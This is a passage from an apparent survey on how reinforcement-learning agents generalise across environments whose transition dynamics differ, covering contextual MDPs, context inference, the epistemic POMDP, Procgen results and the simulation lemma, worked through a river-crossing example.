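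Irpan and Song also see a problem for theory. In mathematical analyses of generalisation, researchers often assume that training finds an optimal policy for the training variants, and then study how well that policy does on the rest. If the variants conflict, the best policy for a small sample of them is a compromise between the variants in that sample, and may not be the policy one wants for the full range. They think good results on such a benchmark are due more to the regularity of the variants and the limits of training algorithms than to any theoretical guarantee.

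Whether the principle holds depends on how one divides a task into variants. Irpan and Song give an example where it holds. If chance affects only the starting state, one can treat each random seed as a variant, and a policy that is optimal from every start is optimal for every seed. Treating each seed as a variant does not work when chance affects the transitions. A dry bridge, for example, holds nine times out of ten. If each outcome counted as a separate variant, the best return would be 1 where the bridge is going to hold and 0.6 where it isn't, for an average of 0.96. No agent could achieve this average without foreseeing the outcome, although the task itself has not changed.

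### Replies to the argument

Changing the dynamics does not always change the best action. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris say that the pole's mass and length do not affect the optimal policy in CartPole, because the cart should always move in the direction the pole is falling. If so, a benchmark that hides the pole's length would still satisfy the principle.

Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 versions of CartPole with different pole lengths, without telling it the length, and a separate specialist on each version. The general agent scored at least 30 points less than the specialists on average and completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes. Benjamins and colleagues present this as evidence of an optimality gap, their term for average regret. But if one policy is optimal for all pole lengths, as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris remark, the general agent had all the information it needed,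 and the gap must come from the difficulty of learning 64 versions at once. Their remark is informal, and they varied the length over a narrower range, so some of the gap may still be due to missing information, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Beukman and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores the context can do nearly as well as one that knows it, but can also do arbitrarily badly. In their theorem, the context determines where the agent must go, and a policy that ignores it has to act the same way in every variant. If the target areas overlap, the policy can do well by heading straight for the overlap. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them one after another and can do arbitrarily badly. Beukman and colleagues expect performance to depend more generally on whether progress in one variant is also progress in the others, although the theorem concerns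 goals and the rest of their paper is about dynamics.

One can also reject the requirement that a single policy be optimal everywhere. The manufacturer of a delivery robot may only want it to do well on average over the floors it is likely to encounter. Some policy has the highest average return even if it is not the best one for each floor, and Irpan and Song accept that such a policy may be sufficient in practice. This seems right, so the principle is too strict as a condition for a useful benchmark. It still matters for interpreting results, because where it fails, an agent can fall short of the best return in every variant even after learning everything there was to learn.

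The other reply is that the argument applies only to memoryless policies. A single observation does not show acceleration, but two successive ones do, so an agent that remembers its actions and their results can often work out how strong gravity is. Irpan and Song themselves recommend giving the policy its history to restore unchanged optimality.

### The river crossing at equal odds

The river crossing shows how much an agent gains from visibility and memory. Suppose the bridge is dry in half of the episodes and icy in the other half.

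| What the agent has | Best policy | Return when dry | Return when icy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible surface | bridge if dry, detour if icy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hidden surface, no memory | detour | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hidden surface, memory | test, then bridge if dry and detour if icy | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

When the surface is hidden, an agent without memory cannot use the test's result, so taking the test only lowers its return by 0.05. Always taking the bridge would earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average, which is less than the detour earns, so the detour is the best choice. Choosing randomly between the bridge and the detour gives an average return between the two.

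An agent without memory that earns 0.60 here has learned the task perfectly. An agent that sees the surface earns 0.75, and the difference of 0.15 is due to the missing information, so further training would not recover it. Memory recovers two thirds of the difference, and the remaining 0.05 is lost to testing the surface.

Memory does not quite satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality, however. The policy with memory earns 0.85 on a dry bridge, where 0.90 is possible, and 0.55 on an icy one, where 0.60 is possible. It is the best policy for an agent that cannot see the surface, but it is optimal in neither variant, because the agent must choose its first action before it has learned anything, and no first action is best in both. Irpan and Song's remedy therefore works exactly only when the agent can find out the context without losing reward. It works approximately when the loss is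 small, as it may be for a robot that needs only a few steps to sense how slippery the floor is.

The usefulness of memory also depends on the mix of variants. If the bridge is dry with probability p, the testing policy earns 0.55 + 0.3p. This is more than the detour's 0.60 when p is above 1/6, and more than the 0.2 + 0.7p from always taking the bridge when p is below 7/8. When p is below 1/6 or above 7/8, it is better to act on the likelier condition without testing. An agent trained only on dry bridges would have no reason to learn to test, even with a perfect memory, and would earn 0.2 on an icy one.

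### Giving the context to the policy

If the context is available as a list of numbers, the simplest approach is to append them to the observation and train as usual. Beukman and colleagues describe this as the most common method, but object that it ignores a difference between context and observation. A robot's joint angles change after every action, while the friction of the floor stays the same for a long time. A network that receives both in one list has to learn this difference during training, and may fail to separate the two.

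Their alternative, the Decision Adapter, lets the context alter how the network processes the state. The main network turns the state into an action through a series of layers. A second network, called a hypernetwork because its output is the weights of another network, receives only the context c. It produces the weights H(c) of a small module A, the adapter, which sits between two layers of the main network. When the features x arrive from the earlier layer, the adapter computes a correction and adds it:

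x ← x + A(x; H(c))

The next layer works on the corrected features. If the context is the robot's load, a heavier load gives a different correction to the same joint angles. A hypernetwork can produce an adapter for any value of c. Engineers in other fields often train a separate adapter for each task, but this would leave the agent with no adapter for a new load. In several environments, Beukman and colleagues found that agents with the adapter generalised better than agents with an appended context. The agents with the adapter were also more robust when the context included irrelevant variables, which is useful because engineers often don't know which quantities affect the dynamics.

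### Inferring the context from history

When the context cannot be measured, as is often the case, an agent can try to infer it from its recent transitions (state, action and next state). One approach, which Irpan and Song credit to Yu and colleagues, is to train a policy that takes the true parameters as input and another model that estimates them from the history. During a test, the policy uses the estimates instead. Another approach, which Peng and colleagues used for a robot controller, is to train a recurrent network on many different dynamics and rely on it to infer the parameters.

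Most of the recent methods use a separate encoder, a network that condenses the last few dozen transitions into a short vector z. The encoder is trained through a second network, which has to predict the next state from z, the current state and the action. If the variants differ in gravity, the second network can predict well only when z contains information about gravity. The policy then uses z as it would use a visible context.

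Researchers disagree about whether the policy's own learning should influence z. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) think it should, because a policy that will not change after training needs only the information that bears on its own behaviour. They therefore train the encoder to improve the policy rather than to make better predictions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) instead trains the encoder only on prediction errors, along with a hypernetwork that turns z into adapter weights shared by the policy and the network that estimates returns. This is meant to make the adapters reflect the dynamics rather than whatever happened to earn reward in training.

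*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to use a dedicated encoder. An ordinary recurrent network has to store everything about the episode in one memory of limited size, so storing information about gravity leaves less room for information about where things are. Röder and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a short window of transitions contains nearly all the available information about the context, and they estimate that about 64 steps are enough in typical control tasks. One condition is that the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce distinguishable histories. This is easier for a walking robot, which learns something about friction with every step, than for the agent at the river, which learns nothing about the bridge by taking the detour,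 however good its encoder. Röder and colleagues also note that the theorem does not show how well a policy will use the information in z.

Hidden dynamics also cause problems for agents that prepare for new reward functions, because how often a policy visits each state depends on T_c. An agent that cannot tell which T_c applies will evaluate a new goal using the wrong state-visit frequencies. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) therefore adds memory to these methods. In one set of experiments, Jeen trained the agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at 1.0 times, between the training values, and at 2.0 times, beyond them.

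### Using derivatives of the dynamics

All of these methods need training variants with different dynamics, which can be expensive to build. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context c₀ and calculate what would have happened in nearby ones. They assume that the context is visible and that the simulator reports, for every step, how the next state would change with a small change in the context, which is the derivative ∂s′/∂c. For deterministic dynamics, the next state in context c is then approximately

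s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · (c − c₀)

They correct the reward in the same way, label the altered step with the context c, and train a policy that takes c as input.

Suppose a push adds 0.2 metres per second to the velocity of a 1-kilogram cart. The added velocity is 0.2/m for a cart of mass m, so its derivative at 1 kilogram is −0.2 per kilogram. For a cart of 1.1 kilograms, the method predicts 0.18, and the true value is 0.1818. For 1.2 kilograms, it predicts 0.16, and the true value is 0.1667. Doubling the distance from the training context makes the error almost four times as large. For 2 kilograms, the method predicts that the push adds no velocity, and the true value is 0.1.

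Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in the agent's estimated returns also grows at most in proportion to the square of the distance from c₀, if the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough. They confirmed this on a small grid world where they could calculate the returns exactly. With neural networks, agents trained using their method generally performed nearly as well as an agent trained on real samples from the neighbouring contexts, and sometimes better on a pendulum task. In their two largest robot tasks, however, the context was the robot's target running speed or direction. These tasks test generalisation to new goals, so the evidence about new dynamics comes from the simpler environments. The method also does not apply to contexts such as "dry" and "icy", which have no values in between.

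### When the true context does not help

An agent that knows the true context can ignore it, so the best possible policy with the context is never worse than the best one without it. In experiments, however, agents given the true context have sometimes done worse. Benjamins and colleagues found that the context clearly helped a simulated walker in a fluid of varying viscosity, where the agent learned faster and failed less often in the tests. On a pendulum of varying length, the context made no meaningful difference to the average return. When they varied gravity and pole length together in CartPole, the agent without the context did much better. They suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length partly cancel out, so the agent did not need the context.

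Ndir and colleagues compared four agents that used the same learning algorithm. One received no context, one received the context's true value, and two inferred it from history. One of these two used an encoder trained beforehand to predict the next state, and the other used one trained together with the policy. The table gives the area under each agent's learning curve, averaged over 10 runs. Higher values are better, since the area increases with faster learning and higher returns.

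| Environment (what varied) | No context | True context | Inferred, encoder trained separately | Inferred, encoder trained with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (time between steps) | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum (length) | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar (engine power) | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot (torso mass) | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

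MountainCar comes closest to the situation that Irpan and Song describe. The engine power was positive in some variants and negative in others, so the same throttle could push the car in opposite directions. Nearly every state is therefore a conflict state, and the agent without the context achieved almost nothing. In CartPole, all four agents did about equally well, which suggests that the context hardly affected the best action.

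The result for Ant is harder to explain. Knowing the true mass of the torso should not have hurt, but the agent that received it did far worse than the one that received nothing. Ndir and colleagues had called the agent with the true context an upper bound. That is true of what is achievable, but not of what a particular algorithm achieves in a limited time, and theirs had only 30,000 steps. It also trained on just six masses. Such an agent sees thousands of states but has only six examples from which to learn what the extra number means.

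The results above are from training. For the tests, Ndir and colleagues rescaled the scores so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent trained only on the default context scores 1. The agent whose encoder was trained with the policy scored 1.01 on pendulum lengths within the training range and −0.03 on lengths outside it. In MountainCar, this agent had done much better in training than the one with the separately trained encoder, but in the tests it scored 0.09 and the other agent scored 0.59. Agents that could infer the context in familiar variants thus did not always behave well in unfamiliar ones.

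Röder and colleagues report the opposite: inference helped most outside the training range. In their main task, Ball-in-Cup, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The agents trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and were tested with gravity from 0.98 to 19.6, and the string length varied in a similar way. Within the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the agent that inferred the context scored 0.372, two agents that received the true values scored 0.278 and 0.227, and an agent with no context scored about 0.20. These agents received positions and velocities as numbers. With camera images, the inferring agent's lead was smaller, at 0.273 against 0.242 and 0.187.

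Röder and colleagues suggest that the agents given the true values overfitted to them. These agents never received a gravity of 19.6 as an input in training, so nothing in their training determined how their networks would respond to it. The encoder may have done better because it worked from the ball's motion. When the researchers changed one of the eight numbers in z, the agent predicted both a shorter string and stronger gravity. The timing of a pendulum's swing depends mainly on the ratio of its length to gravity, so a code that combines the two may be closer to what the agent needs than the separate true values.

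The advantage was modest in absolute terms and inconsistent. All the scores outside the training range were low. A random run of the inferring agent beat a random run of the agent with no context with a probability somewhat above 0.6, which Röder and colleagues call moderate. On a walking task with camera images, an agent with the true context did slightly better than the inferring agent outside the training range, by 0.777 to 0.758. Röder and colleagues had also developed two versions of their method, and a different one did better on each task. These experiments show that the return of an agent with the true context is an unreliable estimate of the best achievable return, because that agent may have learned badly.

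### Dynamics that change during an episode

Everything so far assumes that T_c stays the same from the start of an episode to the end. Korkmaz's survey contains a much broader definition. It describes a class of training methods that modify the transition probabilities at every time step t, replacing the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a with

P̂(s,a,s′) = F_t(H,s,a,s′)

Here H is the full history so far, including states, actions and rewards, and F_t can be a different function at each step. Korkmaz pairs each such method with a test in which the evaluator runs the trained policy and applies F_t at every step. H is then the history of that policy's own transitions. Training and testing can use the same modification or different ones.

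If F_t ignores the history and is the same at every step, the test consists of a single new variant with its own T_c. If F_t changes at step 50, the floor becomes slippery halfway through the episode. If F_t depends on the history, the floor can become slippery because the robot has been walking on it. The contextual MDP allows these two kinds of change only if the changing quantity is part of the state.

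The definition places no limit on how adversarial F_t may be. It would allow a bridge that gives way whenever the agent has just tested it and found it dry, in which case neither memory nor any encoder would help. Anyone who claims that an agent generalises in this sense therefore has to specify which modifications they mean.

Even a change that looks harmless reduces the value of what an agent has found out. Suppose a dry bridge ices over between the test and the crossing with probability f. After a dry result, the bridge now holds with probability 0.9 − 0.7f, and the average return of the testing policy falls from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.35f. When f exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), this return is below 0.60, so the agent should take the detour without testing. An agent trained on bridges that never change would keep testing and trusting the result.

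*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a model that lies between these two extremes. It extends the HiP-MDP to two agents acting together and gives the hidden parameter z a transition function of its own, so that z can change during an episode, but only according to a fixed rule. In the simplest case, where the next value of z depends only on the current one, an agent that knows the rule would update its belief by

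b′(z′) ∝ Σ_z P(z′|z) · T(s′|s,a,z) · b(z)

The sum that the HiP-MDP removed is needed again here. Old evidence is as informative as new evidence when the parameter is fixed, but the factor P(z′|z) makes the agent less certain after every step, so it has to keep observing its partner for as long as they work together.

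## Rewriting different transition functions as one

The river crossing has two transition functions, one for a dry bridge and one for an icy bridge. We could also describe it with a single transition function that depends on the surface. If the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, so is the line between "same dynamics" and "different dynamics". In that case, researchers who seem to disagree about generalisation may only be describing the same problem differently.

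### Putting the context into the state

The contextual MDP with states (s,c), introduced in the background section, already combines a family of transition functions T_c into one:

T((s′,c′)|(s,c),a) = T_c(s′|s,a) if c′ = c, and 0 otherwise

The combined function looks up the context and applies the matching rule. For the bridge, this gives

T((across,dry)|(start,dry),bridge) = 0.9

T((across,icy)|(start,icy),bridge) = 0.2

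Rewriting the transition functions as one doesn't change the probability of any course of events under a given policy, so each policy's return also stays the same, and no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. We can also split a single transition function into several. In Amidar, for example, we can treat the layout of the board as part of the state or as a label for separate transition functions.

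Irpan and Song call this construction "conceptual but impractical". It satisfies their principle of unchanged optimality if the policy receives the pair (s,c). But the context can be part of the state without being part of the agent's input. An agent that still sees only s has the same available policies as before, and so the same best return. Letting it see c as well changes the set of available policies from π(a|s) to π(a|s,c). In the river example, this raised the average return from 0.60 to 0.75. Irpan and Song note that such changes make approaches difficult to compare, because each representation allows a different set of policies.

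### When the context only selects the starting state

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* takes the rewriting further when observations are Markov, meaning that the current observation and action determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. Such observations don't have to show the whole context. In Four Rooms, the picture shows the doorways and the goal, which the agent needs, but not the square where it began the episode, which no longer matters.

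Under this condition, the observations can serve as the states of a new MDP with one transition function. Two contexts that produce the same first observation behave identically from then on, because nothing outside the observation affects what happens. The context therefore matters only through the distribution of the first observation o₀:

p(o₀) = Σ p(c) · p(o₀|c), with the sum running over all contexts c

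If the agent can see the surface of the bridge, the river crossing has two starting states, one with a dry bridge and one with an icy bridge. An agent that trains only on dry bridges never encounters the icy start, since none of its actions can freeze the bridge. A new transition function can therefore be redescribed as an unreachable starting state. The paper adds that this simplification does not make the problem easy, since the new starting states can have complicated dynamics of their own.

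The reduction fails when the surface is hidden. Both contexts then produce the same first observation, but the bridge holds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. If the contexts are equally likely, the bridge holds with probability 0.55 for an agent that walks straight onto it, and 0.9 for an agent that has first tested the surface and found it dry. Both agents have the same current observation, so no transition function over observations alone gives the right probability for both.

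So one problem can be described as having the same transition function or different ones, but using the two descriptions interchangeably makes them less informative. Every benchmark with Markov observations has a single transition function once the observations become the states. A robot that receives the friction of the floor as an input would face "the same dynamics" on tiles and on ice. The phrase is informative only if the researcher says what belongs to the state and what belongs to the context. It is usually more useful to know which observations the agent could encounter in training and which actions it could try there, neither of which depends on the description.

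### Random seeds

Seeds are the hardest case because they can make randomness look like a difference between variants. A simulator's random numbers come from a generator whose seed determines the whole sequence. If the state includes the seed and a count of the numbers used so far, every transition becomes deterministic. Irpan and Song distinguish randomness within one MDP from randomness that makes two MDPs different, but they concede that the distinction may be subjective.

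Suppose an agent trains on ten dry bridges, each with its own seed, and nine of them hold. If the agent can recognise each seed, it can learn to take the bridge in those nine cases and the detour in the tenth, earning an average of (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. This knowledge doesn't help on new seeds, where taking the bridge earns 0.9 on average.

If we treat each seed as a context, we will report a generalisation gap of 0.06 and conclude that the agent memorised its training variants. If we instead treat the collapse as chance within a single environment, then the agent trained and tested on the same variant, and the extra 0.06 came from replaying the same ten random draws. A second agent, which always takes the bridge, earns 0.9 on new dry seeds and 0.2 on ice. It has learned a habit that works for only one transition function, without memorising anything about particular seeds.

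Irpan and Song describe these failures as two layers of memorisation. At the lower layer, a policy works on a limited number of seeds from one environment and fails on the others. At the higher layer, it works on every seed from that environment but fails in similar environments. They consider both to be valid generalisation problems. Saying that an agent "memorised" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it memorised the outcomes of particular random draws or the behaviour of one variant of the environment.

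Kirk and colleagues count Procgen's level seeds as contexts, but not the seeds behind ordinary chance events, because researchers choose the training levels. The distinction therefore depends on what the experimenter controls, so the same simulator could be classified either way.

Their convention seems better for judging how well an agent acts, because it does not require the agent to foresee chance events. Counting seeds is still a useful check when training uses only a few, as with the ten bridges.

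### One function does not mean known dynamics

Combining the transition functions also doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned anything about the part that applies in the test. For example, dry bridges might hold with probability 0.9 in two worlds, while icy bridges hold with probability 0.2 in the first world and 0.95 in the second, where the ice is rough. Each world has a single transition function over surfaces and positions, and the two functions agree wherever the bridge is dry.

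An agent that trains only on dry bridges has the same experiences, with the same probabilities, in both worlds, so a learning algorithm has no basis for producing different policies in them. But if the agent later sees ice, it should take the detour in the first world and the bridge in the second. Taking the bridge loses 0.4 in the first world, and taking the detour loses 0.35 in the second.

Kirk and colleagues make the same point about contextual MDPs in general. One can easily design families of these MDPs in which generalisation to new contexts is impossible without strong knowledge of those contexts, so an agent's success always depends on some further assumption. In the two worlds, seeing the ice doesn't help because the agent doesn't know what ice does.

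### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn this lack of knowledge into a kind of partial observability. They treat all the contexts as parts of one large MDP, and the agent experiences only some of it in training. Many different MDPs are consistent with that experience, and the agent does not know which one is real. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited knowledge and would shrink with more data.

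Let D be the training experience and P(M|D) the probability that M is the true MDP, given D. The epistemic POMDP is an imaginary problem in which each episode works as follows:

1. Chance draws an MDP M from P(M|D) and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.
2. The agent sees the current state s but not M.
3. After action a, the next state and the reward follow the rules of M.

The hidden state is the pair (M,s), and its transition function is

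T((M′,s′)|(M,s),a) = T_M(s′|s,a) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise

This is the construction from the start of the section, except that the context is now a hypothesis about the whole environment. The agent may be able to observe everything in the real environment, but it cannot observe which hypothesis is true.

Proposition 5.1 in the paper links this imaginary problem to the real test. If nature draws the true MDP from the prior P(M), and the agent's experience D comes from that MDP, then for every policy π

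E[J(π,M) | D] = J_epi(π)

where J(π,M) is the policy's average return in M and J_epi(π) is its average return in the epistemic POMDP. The proof is short. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP uses one MDP, drawn from P(M|D), so the policy's return there is the average of J(π,M) over that distribution. The expected test return, given the training experience, is the same average. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the one with the highest expected test return.

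The epistemic POMDP may have no optimal policy that is both memoryless and deterministic, whereas a fully observable MDP always has one. An agent may therefore need memory or randomness to generalise, even where an agent that knew the environment would need neither. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

Their zookeeper example shows how the best policy in training can be the wrong one for testing. A robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After training, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so using the map is the better choice there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if the chance of this is more than 5 per cent, it should look through the windows instead.

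Looking through the windows is suboptimal in every individual zoo, because each map is correct and a robot that knew how to read it would always succeed. It is the better choice only because the robot doesn't know whether it is reading the new map correctly. Training for the highest return in the training zoos will not teach the robot to look through the windows, because it makes no mistakes with those maps.

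### Guessing the same image repeatedly

In ordinary image classification, a program gets one guess per image, so its best guess is the label it considers most likely. Ghosh and colleagues built a game to show how repeated decisions change this. An agent sees an image and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess reduces the agent's reward, and the agent has to guess again for the same image.

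Each image has one true label, so the game is fully observable, and an agent that knew the labels would give the right one. A standard agent learns to do this for its training images. If it gets a new image wrong, the image stays the same, so the agent can repeat the same wrong guess until the episode ends.

Suppose the agent thinks that a new image is a shirt with probability 0.7, a coat with probability 0.2 and a pullover with probability 0.1, and suppose these probabilities are accurate. An agent with memory can work through the labels in that order, which takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 guesses on average. An agent without memory should guess at random. If it picks label i with probability qᵢ, it needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average when i is correct, so its overall average is

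Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that label i is correct. This is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, and the average is then about 2.6 guesses. An agent that always says "shirt" needs one guess in 70 per cent of cases and never succeeds in the rest. If the game stops after 20 guesses, it uses 6.7 on average.

The same arithmetic explains a more surprising result in the paper, that a policy can be almost certainly optimal and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose there are two labels, one of which is correct with probability 0.99, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and a limit of 200 guesses. Always guessing the more likely label gives an average penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2, whereas tossing a coin for each guess gives about 1.

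Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. On new images, policies that accounted for uncertainty about the label did better than a policy that committed to one answer. However, the game is designed to penalise commitment. In a task where a mistake leads to a new situation, as it often does for a moving robot, an agent may recover without planning for uncertainty.

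### LEEP and later results on Procgen

One cannot calculate P(M|D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP trains four policies, each on its own sample of the training levels. It acts using a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to one. If one policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and another gives right 0.9, the combined policy chooses between them at random. If all four agree on an action, it takes that action. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined policy.

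In 2021, they reported significant gains over existing methods on Procgen, based on tests on four games with 200 training levels each. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later compared LEEP with PPO and a new method, ExpGen. Like LEEP, ExpGen trains several policies, but when they disagree during a test, it explores until it reaches a state where they agree. The table gives average scores after 50 million training steps on 200 levels.

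| Game | Levels | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | training | 9.45 | 9.84 | 9.71 |
| Maze | test | 5.78 | 6.78 | 8.33 |
| Heist | training | 7.97 | 6.86 | 9.62 |
| Heist | test | 2.54 | 4.42 | 6.91 |

LEEP did better than PPO on the test levels of both games, and ExpGen did better than LEEP. LEEP's gap in Heist, 2.44, is slightly smaller than ExpGen's 2.71, but only because LEEP did so much worse in training. LEEP hardly learned in some other games, with training scores of 1.9 in Miner and 4.6 in Climber, compared with PPO's 12.86 and 8.76. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and LEEP may have been tuned less carefully there than its inventors would have tuned it. ExpGen has weaknesses too, with a training score of 5.95 in BigFish, compared with PPO's 14.24.

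The improvements in Maze and Heist are what one would expect if agents get stuck by repeating mistakes, and ExpGen's lead suggests that what an agent does when uncertain matters a lot. But combining several policies can also reduce overfitting for other reasons. LEEP has no memory, so its results are evidence about the value of randomness, not the value of adapting during an episode. Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying observations and starting states but not dynamics, so these scores are evidence about how the methods handle unfamiliar levels, not unfamiliar transition functions.

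*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. The paper distinguishes this framework from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a range of tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones. In meta-reinforcement learning there are several real environments, whereas in the epistemic POMDP there is only one, and the agent is unsure what it is like.

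If the bridge over the river freezes on half of all nights, the variety is real, and no amount of data will make the next night certain. If its condition never changes but the agent does not know it, the uncertainty is epistemic, and one look at the surface would remove it. The best policy for a single crossing is the same in both cases if the odds of ice are the same, but training differs. An algorithm can train on actual examples of both conditions when the variety is real, but under epistemic uncertainty it has to construct the alternatives from its own beliefs. For this reason, the paper concludes that meta-learning methods need modification before they can solve an epistemic POMDP.

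### Where the prior comes from

Proposition 5.1 assumes that nature draws the true environment from the agent's prior. This assumption matters for the earlier agent that has trained only on dry bridges and now sees an icy one. Suppose it gives probability w to the hypothesis that ice makes no difference, in which case the bridge holds with probability 0.9, and probability 1 − w to the hypothesis that icy bridges hold with probability 0.2. It expects to earn 0.2 + 0.7w from the bridge, which is more than the detour's 0.6 when w is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

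With w = 0.9, the agent takes the bridge and expects to earn 0.83. If ice is slippery, the agent earns 0.2. The proposition still holds for the average over all the worlds in the prior, but the agent crosses the river in only one of them.

Small errors in the prior have a limited effect on a policy's expected return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in expected return is at most the total variation distance between the assumed distribution P(M|D) and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of environments. An agent with memory can also correct its beliefs during a long episode if its prior gave the true environment nonzero probability. But in the river example, the first attempt on the ice ends the episode, so the agent has no time to learn.

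More training on dry bridges would not help either. Each crossing of a dry bridge is equally likely under both hypotheses, so w is still 0.9 after a thousand crossings. The probabilities for the untested part of the environment come entirely from the prior.

LEEP has no explicit prior and uses disagreement between its four policies as a stand-in for uncertainty, but the policies can all be wrong in the same way. In CoinRun, where every training level has the coin at the right-hand end, four policies trained on different samples of levels could all learn to run to the right. They would then agree in a level where the coin is somewhere else, and the combined policy would run past it. Standard Procgen tests are easier for such a method because the training and test levels come from the same generator.

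Training on dry bridges is informative about icy ones only if the prior links the two. For example, an agent might assume that ice lowers the probability of a safe crossing by at most 0.1. After learning that dry bridges hold with probability 0.9, it could conclude that taking an icy bridge earns at least 0.8 on average. It would be right to prefer the bridge to the detour if the assumption were true, but at this river ice lowers the probability by 0.7.

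## How similar transition functions must be

Researchers often assume that the transition functions in a family of variants of an environment differ at most slightly. They hope that a policy that works in one variant will work nearly as well in the others. Whether it does depends on how they measure the difference, how long an episode lasts and what else the variants have in common.

### Total variation distance

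The usual measure compares the probabilities of the possible next states. For two probability distributions P and Q, the total variation distance is

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|, with the sum running over all states s′

This distance limited the effect of a wrong prior in the previous section. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The dry bridge holds with probability 0.9 and the icy bridge with probability 0.2, so the distance between their distributions is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7.

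Malik, Li and Ravikumar, in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, limit this distance everywhere. Any two variants M₁ and M₂ have the same states and actions, and for every state s and action a

TV(T₁(·|s,a), T₂(·|s,a)) ≤ ξ_tr and |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| ≤ ξ_r

A set of robot tasks with the same physics and different goals has ξ_tr = 0 and ξ_r > 0. The condition covers every state, so a large difference in transitions at one state makes ξ_tr large, even if no sensible policy ever visits that state.

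### The simulation lemma

Suppose that an episode lasts H steps and that its total reward always lies between 0 and 1. A classical result, the simulation lemma, then limits how much the average return of a policy π can change from one variant to another. In the version that Malik and colleagues prove,

|J(π,M₁) − J(π,M₂)| ≤ ξ_r·H + ξ_tr·H

We can see why the errors add up by running the policy in both variants side by side. As long as both runs are in the same state, the policy can take the same action in each, and we can draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most ξ_tr. The runs therefore separate within H steps with probability at most ξ_tr·H. If they separate, their returns can differ by at most 1. If they don't, they pass through the same states, and their rewards differ by at most ξ_r at each step.

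In a river crossing without the test, the agent spends one step walking to the river and one step crossing it, so H = 2. If ice lowers the bridge's success probability from 0.9 to 0.85, then ξ_tr = 0.05 and the bound is 0.10. The true difference for an agent that takes the bridge is 0.05. The bound is twice as large because it allows for a difference at both steps, but walking to the river is the same in both variants. If ice lowers the probability to 0.2, the bound is 1.4, which gives no information because returns between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The true difference is 0.7 for an agent that takes the bridge and 0 for one that takes the detour.

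If all the training and test variants satisfy the condition, the generalisation gap of any fixed policy is also at most ξ_r·H + ξ_tr·H. The regret in M₂ of a policy that is optimal in M₁ can be twice this bound, because that policy's return may fall by up to the bound between M₁ and M₂, and the return of the best policy for M₂ may rise by as much.

The lemma also requires the policy to act the same way in the same state. A policy that receives the context as an input may act quite differently when the context changes, even if the dynamics barely change. The lemma then doesn't bound the loss, because the agent is in effect following a different policy in each context.

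### Why long episodes are harder

Small differences between transition functions can produce a large difference in expected return. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for crossing a walkway of 100 planks. In one variant every plank holds, and in the other each plank independently holds with probability 0.99. No transition probability differs by more than 0.01, but the probability of crossing falls from 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the expected return falls with it.

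Here the lemma gives a bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1, whereas the true loss is 0.63. Adding up the probabilities overstates the loss because an agent can fall only once. When the rewards are the same in both variants, the side-by-side argument gives a tighter limit of 1 − (1 − ξ_tr)^H, which the walkway reaches exactly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) addresses the same weakness for discounted returns, where a discount factor close to 1 has a similar effect to a long episode. The paper calls the original bound "quite loose", since it becomes uninformative at commonly used discount factors, and proves an optimally tight replacement. A tighter bound doesn't change the agent's actual loss on the walkway, which is 63 per cent of its return.

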